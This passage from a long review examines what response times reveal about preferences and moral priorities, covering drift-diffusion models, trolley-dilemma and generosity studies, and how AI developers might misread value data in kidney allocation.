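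Estimates of people's preferences were similar with and without response times, even where the model fit the times poorly. The two sets of estimates agreed at 0.73 to 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This may mean that including response times does little harm. It may also mean that, with more than 140 choices per person, the choices largely determine the estimates and the times add little.

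### People who judge others by their speed

People also infer preferences from each other's hesitation. Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, showed 415 people videos of someone choosing between two bowls after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. Viewers rated the preference as stronger when the choice was faster, although about one in ten ignored the timing. In a second experiment, the person in the video chose A over B quickly and A over C slowly. Viewers tended to predict that this person would choose C over B, but they were much less confident than when the choices alone determined the answer. They also drew weaker conclusions from speed when they read that the person was feeling careless. The experimenters staged the timings, so these experiments don't test whether the viewers' inferences were correct.

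In *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) could check how accurate the inferences were. Sixteen people chose between ways of dividing points with someone else. Estimates of each person's preferred split from response times alone had a correlation of 0.83 with estimates from choices alone, so the times contained information about the preference. Forty-six observers then followed 12 decisions by each of the sixteen people and guessed that person's preferred split. Depending on the person, they saw only the choices, only the times, both or neither.

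| What observers saw | Correlation of their final guess with the true preference |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.13 (not statistically significant) |
| Times only | 0.41 |
| Choices only | 0.84 |
| Both | 0.84 |

Once observers could see the choices, also seeing the response times didn't improve these guesses or their predictions of four further decisions. Bavard and colleagues can't rule out that noise had already limited how accurate observers could be. Observers who saw only response times tended to guess a split close to their own preferred one, more so than those who saw choices. People who interpret hesitation by eye may therefore be partly reading in their own values.

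### From gambles to moral questions

Nearly all of these tasks involve quick, repeated choices, mostly for real money. Konovalov and Krajbich, whose participants took one to three seconds on average, warn that their results may not carry over to slower and more complex decisions. Dolan (2024) reports in *Decision speed* that Bavard's team was trying to replicate its result in a harder setting.

The differences in response time are small. In the delay task, response times for reversed and repeated choices differed by 0.19 seconds, about as long as it takes to read one word. Two descriptions of kidney patients can easily differ by ten words, so variation in reading time could hide a difference that small. Averaging over hundreds of answers would remove some of that variation, but people who see the same moral dilemma again may remember their answer and repeat it. They also lose nothing by answering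 a hypothetical question carelessly, whereas the experimenters in the money tasks might have paid out any of the answers.

The slowest-tenth method is also harder to apply when options differ in several ways. Suppose two patients differ only in life years and children. If someone is slow to choose between a patient with ten more life years and a patient with one more child, that suggests they treat one child as worth about ten years. The patients in Boerstler and colleagues' study differed on four features, so there are three exchange rates to estimate. Each slow answer gives only one equation relating those rates, so the researcher needs many slow answers, spread over different combinations of features.

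Long moral questions also give people time to reason. Konovalov and Krajbich acknowledge that when someone works through a problem logically, a long response time may reflect careful thought rather than indifference. Researchers could therefore disagree about whether a slow answer shows that the person is well informed or has no view either way.

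## Does a fast moral answer show intuition or a clear preference?

Since 2001, moral psychologists have argued about what fast and slow answers mean. On one view, a fast answer is a gut reaction, which the person might correct if they thought for longer. On the other, the person answers fast because they find one option clearly better, as in the drift-diffusion model, where strong preferences produce quick decisions. Suppose a survey participant takes two seconds to refuse a kidney to a heavy drinker. A researcher who holds the second view would treat the refusal as a sign of a firm priority, while one who holds the first might give it less weight than a slower answer.

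### Sacrificial dilemmas

Most of the evidence comes from sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by harming one. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people accept diverting the trolley and reject pushing the person.

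Utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one with the best overall outcome for everyone affected, so it favours saving the five in both cases. Deontological theories hold that some actions, such as killing, can be wrong even if they lead to a better outcome. Psychologists call accepting the sacrifice a utilitarian answer and refusing it a deontological one. These labels describe only the answers, because most participants probably don't hold either theory.

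Greene's dual-process theory, described in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* (2009), is the best-known account of how people reach these answers. It holds that automatic emotional responses drive deontological judgments and controlled reasoning drives utilitarian ones. On this account, the thought of pushing someone off a bridge triggers an emotional response, and a person who accepts the push has overridden it. The thought of diverting a trolley triggers a weaker response or none.

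Greene and his collaborators first tested this theory in 2001 by scanning people's brains and timing their answers. They called a dilemma "personal" if the action would cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and the harm didn't come from deflecting an existing threat. Pushing someone off a footbridge is personal, but diverting a trolley is not. People took longer to approve of the harm than to disapprove of it in personal dilemmas, but about equally long in impersonal ones. Greene's team concluded that approving of a personal harm takes longer because people have to override their first response.

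This is a reverse inference. Even if reflection takes time, a slow answer may instead reflect reading, caution or near-indifference.

### A result that depended on a few dilemmas

In *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009) examined the 2001 data one dilemma at a time. According to *In defense of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* (Moore, Lee and colleagues, 2011), McGuire and colleagues removed the dilemmas in which fewer than 5% of participants had approved of the action. Several of these described a personal harm with no good reason for it, so almost everyone quickly said no. These quick refusals had lowered the average time for refusing personal harms. Without these dilemmas, approving and disapproving of personal harm took about equally long.

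Greene accepts that the original difference was an artefact and does not support his theory, but he argues that other evidence does. In a 2008 experiment, his team asked people to do a second mental task while they judged dilemmas that divide opinion. The extra task slowed utilitarian judgments but did not affect the speed of deontological ones. He also cites patients with damage to a part of the brain involved in emotion, who made about five times as many utilitarian judgments as healthy people. Neither result relies on the dilemmas that caused the problem in 2001.

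Text length also affected response times. Moore and colleagues note that the personal dilemmas in the 2001 materials were longer and more complex than the impersonal ones, and took longer to answer once outliers were removed. When they wrote personal and impersonal endings to the same stories and matched the endings' lengths to within two words, people answered the personal dilemmas faster.

### Why the less popular answer is usually slower

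A difference in speed can also appear when every dilemma is a genuine one. Suppose 100 people consider the footbridge dilemma, and all of them decide as the drift-diffusion model describes, with a boundary of 1 and no initial leaning. Forty are strongly against pushing, forty are mildly against it and twenty are mildly in favour. (The numbers are invented.)

| View of the push | Drift rate | Mean decision time | Number who accept | Number who refuse |
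|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly against | −2 | 0.48 | 1 | 39 |
| Mildly against | −0.5 | 0.92 | 11 | 29 |
| Mildly in favour | 0.5 | 0.92 | 15 | 5 |

Within each row, accepting and refusing take the same time on average. But across the whole sample, accepting takes about 0.9 on average and refusing about 0.7. This is because more than half of the refusals come from people who find the choice easy, while nearly all the acceptances come from people close to indifference. Nobody in this sample has a second mental system, but a researcher who looked only at the averages might conclude that accepting the sacrifice requires extra reasoning.

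If the forty strong opponents were instead equally strong supporters, the averages would swap. The researcher would then conclude that sacrifice is the intuitive choice and that refusing it requires reflection.

Researchers can avoid this artefact by comparing the two answers at the point where a person is equally likely to give either. If people accept a sacrifice by correcting a faster response, accepting it should still take longer than rejecting it at this point. If only preference strength matters, both answers should take equally long.

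Psychologists have run this test on data from 26 experiments with moral dilemmas. Participants usually answered each dilemma only once, so nobody could observe how often a given person would accept a given sacrifice. The psychologists instead used a model to estimate one score for how willing each participant was to accept sacrifices and another for how hard each dilemma's sacrifice was to accept. When the two scores are equal, the model predicts a 50% chance of either answer.

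At that point there was essentially no difference in response time, with a margin of error of a few per cent. People also took longer to give an answer the less likely they were to choose it, as the preference-strength account predicts. Accepting was slower in some experiments and refusing was slower in others, so a particular set of dilemmas can still produce a difference in either direction.

One pattern in the same data partly fits Greene's view. People who accepted more sacrifices took slightly longer over all their answers, including refusals. They may be more reflective in general, and in other studies people who accept sacrifices tend to do better on logic and arithmetic problems. But if they were slow because they had to override an initial refusal, the delay should have appeared in their acceptances at the 50% point. The drift-diffusion model reproduces the pattern with a higher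 boundary, which represents greater caution.

*Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (Cummins and Cummins, 2012) reports response times for 20 dilemmas, which follow a similar pattern. In the six dilemmas where fewer than 30% of participants accepted the sacrifice, people answered in 4.5 seconds on average. They took 6.5 seconds in the six where between 36% and 62% accepted it, and 5.1 seconds in the eight where at least 67% did. Participants rejected pushing someone off the footbridge in 3.1 seconds, but took 7.4 seconds over whether to divert a train from five workers towards their own terminally ill child, which 52% accepted. The pattern has exceptions, as two dilemmas with the same 67% acceptance rate took 3.7 and 7.6 seconds.

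Preference strength may also explain a finding from Greene's 2008 experiment, which he offers as a clue to why utilitarian judgments aren't slower overall. His team divided the participants into those who often gave utilitarian answers and those who rarely did. Without the extra task, the first group gave utilitarian answers faster than deontological ones, and the second group did the opposite. Greene suggests that an additional process speeds up the first group. A simpler explanation is that each group was quicker to give the answer it usually preferred. This would not explain why the extra task affected utilitarian answers in both groups, so it does not undermine the main result.

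Moore and colleagues defend the dual-process theory by estimating the length of the slow tail of response times instead of the average, which can hide a small number of very slow answers. In personal dilemmas, the tail was longer when people approved of killing than when they disapproved (1.9 seconds against 1.5). In impersonal dilemmas, approving did not produce a longer tail. Moore's team takes this as a sign that people who approve of a personal killing have to resolve a mental conflict. But very slow answers are also a sign of near-indifference. The tails would differ in the same way if people who approved were closer to indifference than those who disapproved, so studies that measure the tail still need to control for preference strength.

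### Is generosity intuitive?

Economists and psychologists have similarly disagreed about whether generosity is intuitive. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people who decided quickly gave more money to a common fund than people who decided slowly. They concluded that cooperation is intuitive and that selfishness takes calculation. Other researchers had found that selfish choices were faster.

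Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, showed that changing the payoffs could produce either result. In Rand's game, each member of a group of four receives 40 units of money and decides how many to contribute. The experimenter doubles the contributions and divides them equally, so each contributed unit pays 0.5 units to every member, including the contributor. Krajbich and colleagues asked 175 people to make this decision and two others, in which each contributed unit paid every member 0.3 or 0.9 units. At 0.9, contributing costs very little and helps the others a lot, whereas at 0.3 it costs more and helps less.

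| Payment to each member per unit contributed | Average contribution | Faster half of participants | Slower half of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

The faster half of participants gave less than the slower half when contributing was unattractive, and more when it was attractive. If generosity were always the quick response, the faster half should have given more in all three versions. The difference in the original version could be chance, but it was in the opposite direction to Rand's result. Krajbich and colleagues point out that Rand's participants contributed slightly more than half of their money on average, while their own contributed slightly less than half.

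Krajbich and colleagues found the same effect of preference strength within individuals. Twenty-five people made 70 choices between a division of money that was better for themselves and one that was better for someone else. They chose the selfish division 64% of the time, taking 2.8 seconds on average, compared with 3.1 for the generous one. The more often someone chose the selfish division, the larger this gap in their response times (a correlation of 0.6). People who chose each option about half the time showed almost no gap. Selfish and generous choices also took about equally long when the estimated difference in value was the same, so the faster average for selfish choices doesn't show that selfishness is intuitive.

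The selection of questions can also make choices look impulsive. In a delay task like Konovalov and Krajbich's, 41 people answered 216 questions each. Across all of them, people took about as long to choose $25 now as to wait for more. Krajbich and colleagues then reanalysed the same answers without the questions on which a typical person would have found waiting attractive. On the remaining 140, choices of immediate money were reliably faster, at 1.15 seconds compared with 1.26 for waiting.

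Rand himself later helped develop an account based on conflict. Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015), in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, argue that people decide slowly when they feel torn between helping and keeping the money, whether or not they are reflecting. In their data, people who gave an intermediate amount took longer than those at either extreme. So the more generous people will be faster in a study where most give either nearly everything or an intermediate amount, and slower in one where most give either nothing or an intermediate amount.

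### Giving people less time

In all of these comparisons, participants chose how long to think, so fast and slow answers may come from people with different preferences. Experimenters can avoid this by assigning people at random to answer quickly or to wait.

Rand, Greene and Nowak had also done this, and people who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than people who had to wait. In 2017, Samantha Bouwmeester led a preregistered replication in 21 laboratories. Among everyone assigned to each condition, time pressure lowered contributions by 0.4 percentage points, compared with an increase of 8.6 points in the original data. About two thirds of the people under time pressure had missed the deadline. When the analysts excluded everyone who had broken the time rule, those under pressure appeared to contribute about ten points more. But this comparison no longer relies on random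 assignment. Those who answer in time may be the ones who found the decision easy, so excluding the rest lets preference strength affect the result again.

Cummins and Cummins limited the time people had to answer sacrificial dilemmas. In their first experiment, 189 students read 20 stories that scrolled up the screen at a fixed speed, which stopped them from reading ahead. Half could then take as long as they liked to answer. The others had about 4.4 seconds before a warning appeared, and two more seconds after it. Time pressure made students less willing to accept the sacrifice in dilemmas that divided opinion and in those where most people accept it. It had no reliable effect in dilemmas where most people refuse.

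This partly supports Greene, because less time meant fewer utilitarian answers. But his theory also predicts the strongest effect when people would have to harm someone intentionally and with their own physical force, since those cases should provoke the strongest emotional reaction. Acceptance of such actions fell less (from 43% to 36%) than acceptance of actions with neither feature (from 54% to 39%). With unlimited time, students also decided faster about the forceful, intentional harms (4.3 seconds on average, against 6.2), although those should involve the most conflict between emotion and reasoning.

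Perhaps people in a hurry just tend to say "no". To check, Cummins and Cummins gave 65 other students six seconds for a first answer and unlimited time for a second. They asked half the students whether it was appropriate to take the action and the other half whether it was appropriate to refuse, so "no" meant accepting the sacrifice for the second half. In the dilemmas that divided opinion, students gave more utilitarian answers the second time with either wording. In the other dilemmas, their answers did not reliably change.

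A single decision process can produce much the same pattern if people lean against harming someone before they consider the case. Suppose the tally of evidence in the drift-diffusion model starts 0.3 of the way towards refusing, and time pressure lowers the boundary from 1 to 0.7. The starting point matters more under time pressure because the person considers less evidence before answering. Acceptance of the sacrifice falls from 77% to 59% when the evidence favours it (a drift rate of 1) and from 35% to 29% when the evidence is evenly balanced. When the evidence is against the sacrifice (a drift rate of −1), acceptance stays low, moving from 6% to 8%.

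As this example shows, we can't tell from an effect of time pressure whether people have two separate systems or one process with an initial bias. Krajbich and colleagues make the same point about biases towards generosity. The example doesn't refute Greene, since someone could reasonably call such a bias an intuition.

In any case, making people reflect has only a small effect on average. Experimenters have tried to encourage or prevent reflection in at least 68 experiments on sacrificial dilemmas, with about 14,000 participants in total. They used time limits, distracting tasks, mental fatigue and instructions to think carefully. On average, more reflection increased utilitarian judgments by 0.06 standard deviations, which is not reliably different from zero. The effect was no larger in the dilemmas that Greene considers the best test of his theory. Small experiments with results against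 the theory also seem to be missing from the published record, and one standard correction for this reduces the estimate to −0.02. Some of these methods may not have changed how much people reflected, but then those experiments wouldn't support the theory either.

### Answering twice

An experimenter can also ask the same person for a quick answer and then a considered one, as Cummins and Cummins did in their second experiment. This can show whether people who end up accepting a sacrifice rejected it at first.

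Bence Bago and Wim De Neys used this two-response design in four studies published in 2019. Participants had to give their first answer under time pressure while remembering a pattern of dots, which left them little capacity for reasoning. They then saw the dilemma again and answered with no time limit. In more than 70% of the cases where people accepted the sacrifice in their final answer, they had already accepted it in their first. Most people who gave utilitarian answers therefore didn't seem to need extra time to correct an initial deontological answer.

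Bago and De Neys conclude that people can have utilitarian intuitions as well as deontological ones, and that the stronger intuition usually decides the answer. Their version of dual-process theory is therefore close to the preference-strength account. An earlier paper, *Dual processes and moral conflict*, distinguishes serial models, in which people begin with a deontological response and may correct it later, from parallel models, in which deontological and utilitarian considerations are both active from the start. It presents evidence that people who refuse a sacrifice are also intuitively sensitive to the number of lives at stake. A person who refuses quickly may therefore still have taken into account the lives that the sacrifice would save.

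The two-response design may overstate how often intuition and reflection agree. People read the story before the timer starts, so some may have begun to reason before giving their "intuitive" answer. People may also repeat their first answer to appear consistent.

### What each side can still claim

Dual-process theorists can still point to the brain-damaged patients and to the link between a reflective style and utilitarian answers. They can also say that the criticism applies only to some versions of their theory. In *Rethinking fast and slow*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) agree that researchers shouldn't label an answer intuitive just because it was fast. They argue that response times are still useful when experimenters deliberately create a conflict and compare problems with and without it.

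Their example comes from reasoning rather than ethics. Participants read that almost everyone in a group is a nurse, and that one member, Paul, seems more like a doctor. Most people go with the stereotype, but they take about five seconds longer than when the numbers and the stereotype agree. If the numbers are less lopsided, such as 700 to 300 instead of 995 to 5, people who follow the stereotype slow down less, but people who follow the numbers take just as long as before. Pennycook and colleagues argue that people who follow the stereotype may not notice a milder conflict, while people who follow the numbers have to override the same stereotype in either case. A simple model of preference strength would struggle to explain why only one of the two answers changed in speed.

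Differences in speed between moral answers mostly disappear when researchers compare equally likely answers, and changing the payoffs can reverse these differences. These findings support the preference-strength account, but they don't show that people have only one decision process. Krajbich and colleagues say their results are compatible with a general bias towards generosity and don't settle the debates about time pressure.

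Researchers still infer mental processes from response times. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Emotion-Driven Moral Evaluation*, timed 30 students as they classified single words, such as "loyalty" and "betrayal", as moral or immoral and as positive or negative. They expected students to classify immoral words more slowly than moral words in the moral task and faster in the emotional one. Response times for the two kinds of word differed in the moral task but not reliably in the emotional task, yet the researchers still concluded that people process emotion first. The difference may be because one kind of word was harder to classify. The students also didn't have to trade one value against another, so we can learn little from their speed about how people resolve a dilemma.

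This evidence gives no good reason to discard fast answers to a survey about kidneys as unreflective. In the invented footbridge sample, the people strongly against pushing decide about twice as fast as everyone else. A researcher who removed the fastest answers would mainly remove theirs, and would then overestimate how willing the group was to accept the sacrifice. Fast answers from people who skipped the text are a separate problem, and researchers can identify these people by asking what the text said. To find out whether someone would keep a quick answer after reflection, researchers have to give them time to think and ask again.

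## What do response times show when moral values compete?

Response times could help researchers estimate moral priorities if moral choices, like choices about money, are slowest when a person is nearly indifferent between the options. Several groups have fitted models to moral choices and response times together. For some of these models, however, researchers measured people's values with questionnaires or ratings and used response times only to check whether those measurements made sense.

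### Choosing quickly between values

Moral foundations theory holds that people have at least five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Psychologists usually measure these with a questionnaire, but people can rate all five highly, so their answers don't show which concern they would put first in a conflict. *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* (Ahluwalia‐McMeddes, Moore and colleagues, 2024) presents the Moral Foundations Conflict Task, which was designed to make people choose between these concerns.

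In the first study, 75 UK students saw pairs of words or short phrases. In half the blocks they picked the worse one, and in the other half the better one. For example, a student might decide whether it is worse to "do something disgusting" (purity) or "cheat to get ahead" (fairness). Each student made 160 choices, 16 for each of the ten possible pairings of values. They were told to follow their gut responses and answer as quickly as possible, and the average answer took 2.5 seconds.

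Students chose the care option in 70% of the pairs that included one, compared with 57% for fairness, 46% for loyalty, 39% for purity and 37% for authority. Ahluwalia‐McMeddes and colleagues compared each student's ranking of the five values in the task with the same student's ranking in the questionnaire. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.50, which means the two rankings put seven or eight of the ten pairs of values in the same order. For some students the rankings were identical, and for at least one they were almost opposite (−0.89).

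The match was similar in a later study of 700 UK adults (0.47). The match did not weaken when students had to count tones during the task or had drunk a measured dose of alcohol, which suggests that the choices did not depend on careful reasoning. But many students counted badly, so they may have partly ignored the tones.

Ahluwalia‐McMeddes and colleagues believe that the task measures people's values better than the questionnaire does, because quick choices make it harder for people to present themselves in a good light. They also report that it better explains the link between values and politics, but their results on this are mixed. Political orientation and two related attitude scales explained more of the variation in task scores than in questionnaire scores for fairness, but less for the other four values. All of these scores are based on what people chose, not on their response times.

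### Why important values can produce fast choices

The team used response times from the first study to fit a drift-diffusion model. They counted an answer as correct if the student chose the value he or she had rated higher in the questionnaire, which happened 64% of the time. They let the drift rate differ for each pairing of ranks, such as a student's first-ranked value against their second.

Evidence built up faster when the two values were further apart in the student's ranking, as expected if strong preferences produce quick answers. It also tended to build up faster when both values ranked high. The drift rate was higher for choices between the first- and second-ranked values than for choices between the second and third, and the same pattern appeared less clearly further down the ranking. Choices involving a student's core values were often faster than choices between values the student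 cared less about.

This casts doubt on the assumption that people take longer over graver conflicts. Someone who hesitates between authority and purity may care little about either, while someone who strongly values both care and fairness may choose between them quickly. Ahluwalia‐McMeddes and colleagues explain this by proposing that the drift rate depends on how strongly a person holds the two values as well as on the difference between them. If they are right, an analyst who uses a model in which only the difference matters will mistake two strongly held values for two values that differ greatly in strength.

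Ranks show the order of a person's values but not the distances between them. In the students' average choices, the gaps between neighbouring values shrink from 13 percentage points at the top of the ranking to 11, 7 and 2 at the bottom. Choices between top values may therefore have been faster partly because those values were further apart.

These answers had no consequences, so the study also doesn't contradict Fudenberg and colleagues' argument that people should think longer when more is at stake.

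Using the questionnaire to define correct answers can also hide strong preferences. Suppose everyone in a group ranks loyalty just above authority in the questionnaire, but half of them quickly choose loyalty in the task and half quickly choose authority. The average drift rate would be close to zero, and the group would seem to have a weak preference even though every member has a strong one.

### Measuring the value of the victims first

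Researchers usually estimate drift rates from the answers they are trying to explain. Psychological Value Theory, developed by the psychologist Dale Cohen and colleagues, instead starts from a separate measurement of value. In Cohen and Quinlan's *Why moral judgments change across variations of trolley-like problems*, American students first said how much they valued various people and things, given that a chimpanzee was worth 1,000 points. Someone who valued a soldier twice as much as the chimpanzee would answer 2,000.

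Students' answers for each item vary, and the theory assumes that one person's sense of the item's value varies in the same way from moment to moment. It then calculates how much the spreads for two potential victims overlap. The spreads for an astronaut and a thief overlap little, so the theory predicts that people will choose between them quickly and consistently. When the spreads overlap almost completely, it predicts that people will choose slowly and pick each victim about half the time.

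This model works much like the drift-diffusion model, except that at each step it draws one value at random for each victim and moves towards saving the one with the higher draw. Because the researchers already know how much the victims' values overlap, they can't adjust those values afterwards to fit the choices or response times.

### The same values with a different reluctance to act

*Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* uses the American students' valuations to predict the answers of students in the UK and China. In each dilemma, one person or group would die unless the participant intervened, and intervening would kill another person or group. To keep reading time out of the results, the experimenters first showed the text with the victims' descriptions masked, and started timing when they revealed the descriptions.

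The experimenters fitted the model with and without a response bias, a tendency to favour one kind of response whoever the victims are. Here the bias was a starting point closer to the "do nothing" boundary. The fit figures are the share of variation in choices and response times that the model explained.

| Participants | Victims | Fit without response bias | Fit with response bias | Estimated shift towards doing nothing |
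|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 UK students | Individuals | 0.84 | 0.88 | 10% |
| 58 UK students | Individuals or groups | 0.91 | 0.91 | 4% |
| 39 Chinese students | Individuals or groups | 0.32 | 0.93 | 57% |

The American students' valuations predicted the Chinese students' answers well only when the model included a strong reluctance to act. On this account, the Chinese students valued the potential victims much as the American and British students did, but needed more evidence before intervening.

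The measured valuations also explained choices better than a count of lives did. Among the UK students who judged groups, the difference in group size explained about a third of the variation in choices and almost none of the variation in response times. A model based on the valuations explained 87% of the variation in the same choices.

The fits are for averages across participants at each level of overlap, so they don't show how well the model would predict one person's choices. The Chinese students took part online on their own computers, while the UK students sat in a laboratory, which could explain some of the difference in bias. The experimenters also removed six UK participants who saved the higher-valued victim no more often than chance, because they assumed these participants weren't paying attention. But someone who never agrees to sacrifice anybody would also save the higher-valued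 victim about half the time, so this filter may have removed people with a firm moral rule.

### What an AI fitted to choices would miss

Suppose an AI developer has data on two people who both refuse to intervene 78.5% of the time in a dilemma with equally valued victims. The first person starts 57% of the way from the midpoint to refusing, and the evidence is evenly balanced. The second starts at the midpoint, but the evidence favours refusing. The table applies the drift-diffusion model to both people, with a boundary of 1.

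| | Share of refusals | Mean decision time when refusing | Mean decision time when intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person: early lean, drift rate 0 | 78.5% | 0.51 | 1.27 |
| Second person: no lean, drift rate 0.65 towards refusing | 78.5% | 0.88 | 0.88 |

From these choices alone, the developer couldn't tell the two people apart. Using a model with no term for reluctance to act, the developer would conclude that both value the person who is currently safe more than the person in danger. If the AI then had to allocate a kidney, neither patient would be safe by default, so reluctance to act wouldn't affect the choice. The AI would still favour one type of patient because of a preference that the first person doesn't have.

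Even without response times, the developer could detect a reluctance to act by asking the question again with the victims' roles reversed. Someone who is reluctant to act will refuse both times, while someone who values one victim more will save that victim both times. The developer can then add a constant for inaction to the choice model. Response times add evidence about the form of the reluctance, since an early lean toward refusing makes refusals faster than interventions.

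That evidence is weaker when the data come from many people. The less popular answer can be slower just because it comes mostly from people who are nearly indifferent, as in the invented footbridge sample. The cross-cultural study fitted its model to pooled averages, so differences between people may have affected its estimates of the starting point.

### When a bias may be a value

In three experiments with American students, Cohen and Quinlan tested where the reluctance to act comes from, and their results make the separation between values and biases less clear. They compared the early lean with another bias, which pushes the evidence towards doing nothing at every step. In their analogy of a race between the two victims, the early lean gives a head start to the person who is safe if nobody acts, while the second bias gives that person faster shoes.

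In the first experiment, students chose to intervene in only 38% of dilemmas, although the person in danger was valued more in about half of them. The model explained 52% of the variation with no bias, 78% with early leans and 87% with a steady push on the evidence. But in this model, a steady push towards doing nothing has exactly the same effect as raising the value of everyone who is safe. The model therefore can't show whether the students had a response bias or put a higher value on people who were already safe.

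Cohen and Quinlan argue that the reluctance to act was a bias, because research on other decisions shows that people shift this kind of bias when how bad a mistake would be changes. They tried to change this in the other two experiments. In one, the person in danger faced several days of torture before death, and students intervened in 44% of dilemmas. The other kept the torture but let students kill the other person with a humane lethal injection in some dilemmas. Students intervened in 48% of dilemmas overall, and the reluctance to act almost disappeared in the injection cases.

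These experiments show that the reluctance responds to consequences, which is hard to explain if it is an automatic objection to using force. They don't show that the reluctance is separate from people's values, because someone who is more willing to act when doing so prevents torture is giving weight to suffering. The model includes only how much people value the victims, so any concern about how they die has to appear in the bias. An AI developer who removed this bias to recover people's "true" priorities would also remove their concern about suffering.

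### Timing Moral Machine choices

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied a similar approach to the Moral Machine's self-driving car dilemmas. Their first model, described in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018), covered only people's choices. In it, people trade off abstract moral dimensions, which could be features, such as age, that many different characters share.

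Kim, Pescetelli and colleagues (2018) then added response times in *Hierarchical Drift-Diffusion Model for Moral Dilemma*. In their model, a person's weights on the moral dimensions determine how fast evidence builds up for each outcome. They fitted it to 6,500 decisions by 500 visitors to the website. An average of 13 decisions per person is too few to estimate many separate weights reliably for each visitor, so the hierarchical model uses the whole group's answers to inform each individual's estimates.

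Kim and colleagues say that their model separates different sources of uncertainty and predicts both choices and response times. Their one-page published summary gives no figures for how much the response times improved predictions of choices, so developers can't judge from it whether collecting the times was worthwhile.

### What counts as a correct moral answer?

Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues (2026), in *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, compared moral choices with choices that have a factual answer. Fifty-three students in Zurich first rated 73 pictures for how serious a moral violation each one depicted and for how much of a frame it covered. Inside a brain scanner, they then saw 320 pairs of these pictures. For half of the pairs they picked the more serious violation, and for the other half the larger picture. They had three seconds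 to make each choice.

The same version of the drift-diffusion model best fitted both the moral choices and the size choices. It had a constant boundary and a drift rate proportional to the difference between the pictures, measured by the person's own severity ratings for moral choices and by actual size for size choices. The closest moral choices and the closest size choices were associated with activity in different brain areas, so a shared model doesn't mean the brain handles both in the same way.

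A size choice was scored as correct if the person picked the picture that covered more of the frame, which the researchers could measure, while a moral choice was scored as correct if the person picked the picture they had earlier rated as more serious. The moral scoring assumes that the rating captured the person's real view and that the view didn't change. The rating scale had steps of 4 points, and the two ratings in the hardest moral pairs were only one step apart. Someone whose view of one picture had shifted by one step could therefore be marked wrong for reporting what they now thought.

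Scoring answers this way also hides some biases. If a person leans towards calling any picture of violence worse before looking closely, that lean will sometimes favour the "correct" picture and sometimes the other one. Zhu and colleagues fixed the starting point halfway between the boundaries, as did Ahluwalia‐McMeddes and colleagues, so neither study could detect such a lean.

People who quickly turned differences in picture size into evidence also tended to do so with differences in moral severity (a correlation of 0.45). A high drift rate in a moral task may therefore partly reflect general mental speed, and an analyst who reads it as a strong moral preference would overestimate how much quick thinkers care. Caution was also correlated across the two tasks (0.54), so a short picture-size task might help researchers adjust for it.

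But caution also depends on the moral question. *Response time modelling reveals evidence for multiple, distinct sources of moral decision caution* (Andrejević, White and colleagues, 2022) studied how people judge others who share money. Participants slowed down when they expected to learn more about whether the recipient deserved the money, and in the model this slowing corresponded to a higher boundary.

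### Did the times add anything about priorities?

The best evidence would come from predicting moral choices that weren't used to fit the model, with and without response times, as Clithero did for ordinary preferences. None of these studies reports that comparison. They took the students' rankings of the five values from choices and questionnaires, the worth of the potential victims from the chimpanzee task, and the seriousness of the violations from ratings. The response times were consistent with all of these measurements, which supports the idea that close moral choices are slow, but they didn't lead to corrections in any of them.

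In the Moral Foundations Conflict Task, answers that matched a student's questionnaire ranking of values took 2.46 seconds on average, and answers that contradicted it took 2.66. Slow answers were therefore somewhat less likely to match the ranking. However, response times typically varied by about 1.5 seconds, so the time taken for a single answer is very weak evidence of whether it matched.

On current evidence, developers have more reason to use moral response times to look for response biases than to adjust trade-off weights. Ahluwalia‐McMeddes and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could run the missing test by estimating each student's priorities from 80 of the 160 choices, with and without the times, and checking which estimates better predict the other 80.

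## What does it mean when people answer the same question differently?

Surveys about moral choices usually ask each question once. If someone would give the kidney to the parent on Monday and to the other patient on Thursday, a survey on Monday records a definite choice of the parent. Asking again shows that the person wavers, which may mean that their preference is weak. But people also change their answers because they weren't paying attention, have reconsidered, or never had a view.

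### Two measures of stability

Response stability is how often a person gives their most common answer to a repeated question. A person who tossed a coin every time would score about 62% on average over ten repetitions, not 50%, because chance often produces an uneven split, and 75% over two repetitions. Studies with few repetitions therefore make people look more stable than they are.

A person who is 80% stable will give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), not 20%. This matters when comparing stability with results from studies that ask each question twice and count the changed answers.

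Response stability also doesn't depend on the order of the answers. Someone who picks the parent five times and then the other patient five times has the same 50% stability as someone who alternates between them. But the single switch suggests a change of mind, while alternating looks more like indifference.

Model stability measures whether a person's priorities as a whole stay the same. Researchers fit one model to a person's answers from one session and another to their answers from a later session. They then use both models to predict choices between thousands of random pairs of patients. Suppose the two models pick the same patient in 80% of pairs. Two unrelated models that each picked patient A half the time would agree on 50% by chance, so researchers correct for this:

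$$\text{model stability}=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}=\frac{0.8-0.5}{1-0.5}=0.6$$

A value of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance.

### Kidney choices over two weeks

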